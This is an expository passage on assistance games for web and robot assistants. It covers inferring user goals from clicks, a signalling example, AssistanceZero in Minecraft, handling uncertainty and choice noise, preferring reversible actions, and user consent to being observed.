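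In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that initially thought all preferences equally likely would learn from this only that the person prefers paperclips, so it would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot will infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

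An observer who assumes that people act only for themselves can't take full advantage of this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that there can be a limit on what such an observer learns. Suppose a page has two links that suit a buyer equally well, and only one of them also suits someone repairing a broken pole. If the person clicks the shared link, an observer who started with a 20% belief in repair can raise it only to 33%, however rational the person is, because half of all buyers would have clicked the same link. If both sides treat clicks as signals, buyers will use the other link, and a click on the shared one will mean repair.

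This idea let a simulated robot identify which of two block shapes a person wanted from a single move. But a shopper is unlikely to work out such a code. An assistant that assumed they had would offer repair guides to every buyer who happened to click the shared link. Lazarski and Fisac argue that assuming people are signalling is still worthwhile, because it makes the robot more responsive to them. On the Web, it seems safer to reserve that assumption for actions plainly meant for the assistant, such as messages and corrections.

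Early assistance games were very small because finding the best strategy takes so much computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, greatly reduced the computation and removed the requirement that the person be rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft, where there were more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs. The assistant predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then searches ahead for useful moves. If it builds a wall too high and the player removes one of the extra blocks, the assistant removes the rest.

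With a simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

Training the assistant required a realistic model of the player. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted people's actions poorly, and the best assistants generally came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. A foraging model could serve a similar purpose on the Web, since it also describes people who search imperfectly. Laidlaw and colleagues left language assistants to future work, and REVOIR has since applied assistance games to conversation, though not yet with real users.

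### Failing safely

Bayes' rule can make an assistant confident in one goal even when none of the goals it considers explains what the person did. The assistant should therefore also check how probable the clicks were under each goal. In the earlier example, buyers and repairers each clicked "A history of camping" about 4% of the time. Three such clicks on similar pages would leave the two goals almost equally probable, but under either goal they would happen less than once in 10,000 visits. If the assistant includes "something else" among the goals, such improbable clicks can lower its confidence in the others. Lazarski and Fisac note that a robot that saw an action this unlikely under every goal would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

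The assistant also shouldn't rely on one value of the choice noise, τ. With τ = 1, the click on "Tents and spare parts" gave "buy" a probability of 0.76, and with τ = 3 it gave 0.61. If the two values seem equally plausible, the average is about 0.69, just below the threshold of 0.70. An assistant that accounted for its uncertainty about τ would therefore ask, even when an error loses nothing.

An assistant should not let any single action rule out a goal. *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries* avoids this in requests for help by giving every word a small "leak" probability, even under goals that seem unrelated to it. The same precaution would help with the back button, which earlier cut the probability of "buy" from 0.76 to 0.02. If people go back 10% of the time for reasons unrelated to the page, the probability falls only to about 0.41.

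When the assistant does act, it should prefer actions the person can undo. Suppose the person notices every mistake and can correct it for a penalty of k, after which the assistant succeeds. Acting first is then better than asking when (1 − p)k is less than c. With k = 5 and c = 3, p only has to exceed 0.40, so the assistant should act on both of the tent results. REVOIR behaved this way when one of its simulated users could correct it, asking fewer questions and needing less clarification overall.

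But the person has to notice the mistake in time. A price table for the wrong tents is easy to spot, but a traveller might not discover that a flight is for the wrong week until after the deadline for changing it. An assistant can reduce the risk by doing only the part it is sure of. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A travel assistant could hold a seat without paying for it.

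The user should also agree to being observed. Horvitz argued that software should interrupt people only with their "express approval", but agreeing to receive help is different from agreeing to be watched. A foraging model uses more than an ordinary browsing history, including the links a person passed over, how far they scrolled and when they gave up. The assistant could ask permission before recording these, keep them on the user's device, and let the user pause the recording or delete any goal it has inferred.

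Consent also affects the inference, because people who know they are being watched may browse differently. Someone worried about an illness might avoid a link about it while the assistant is recording, and in a foraging model that would count as evidence that they weren't interested.
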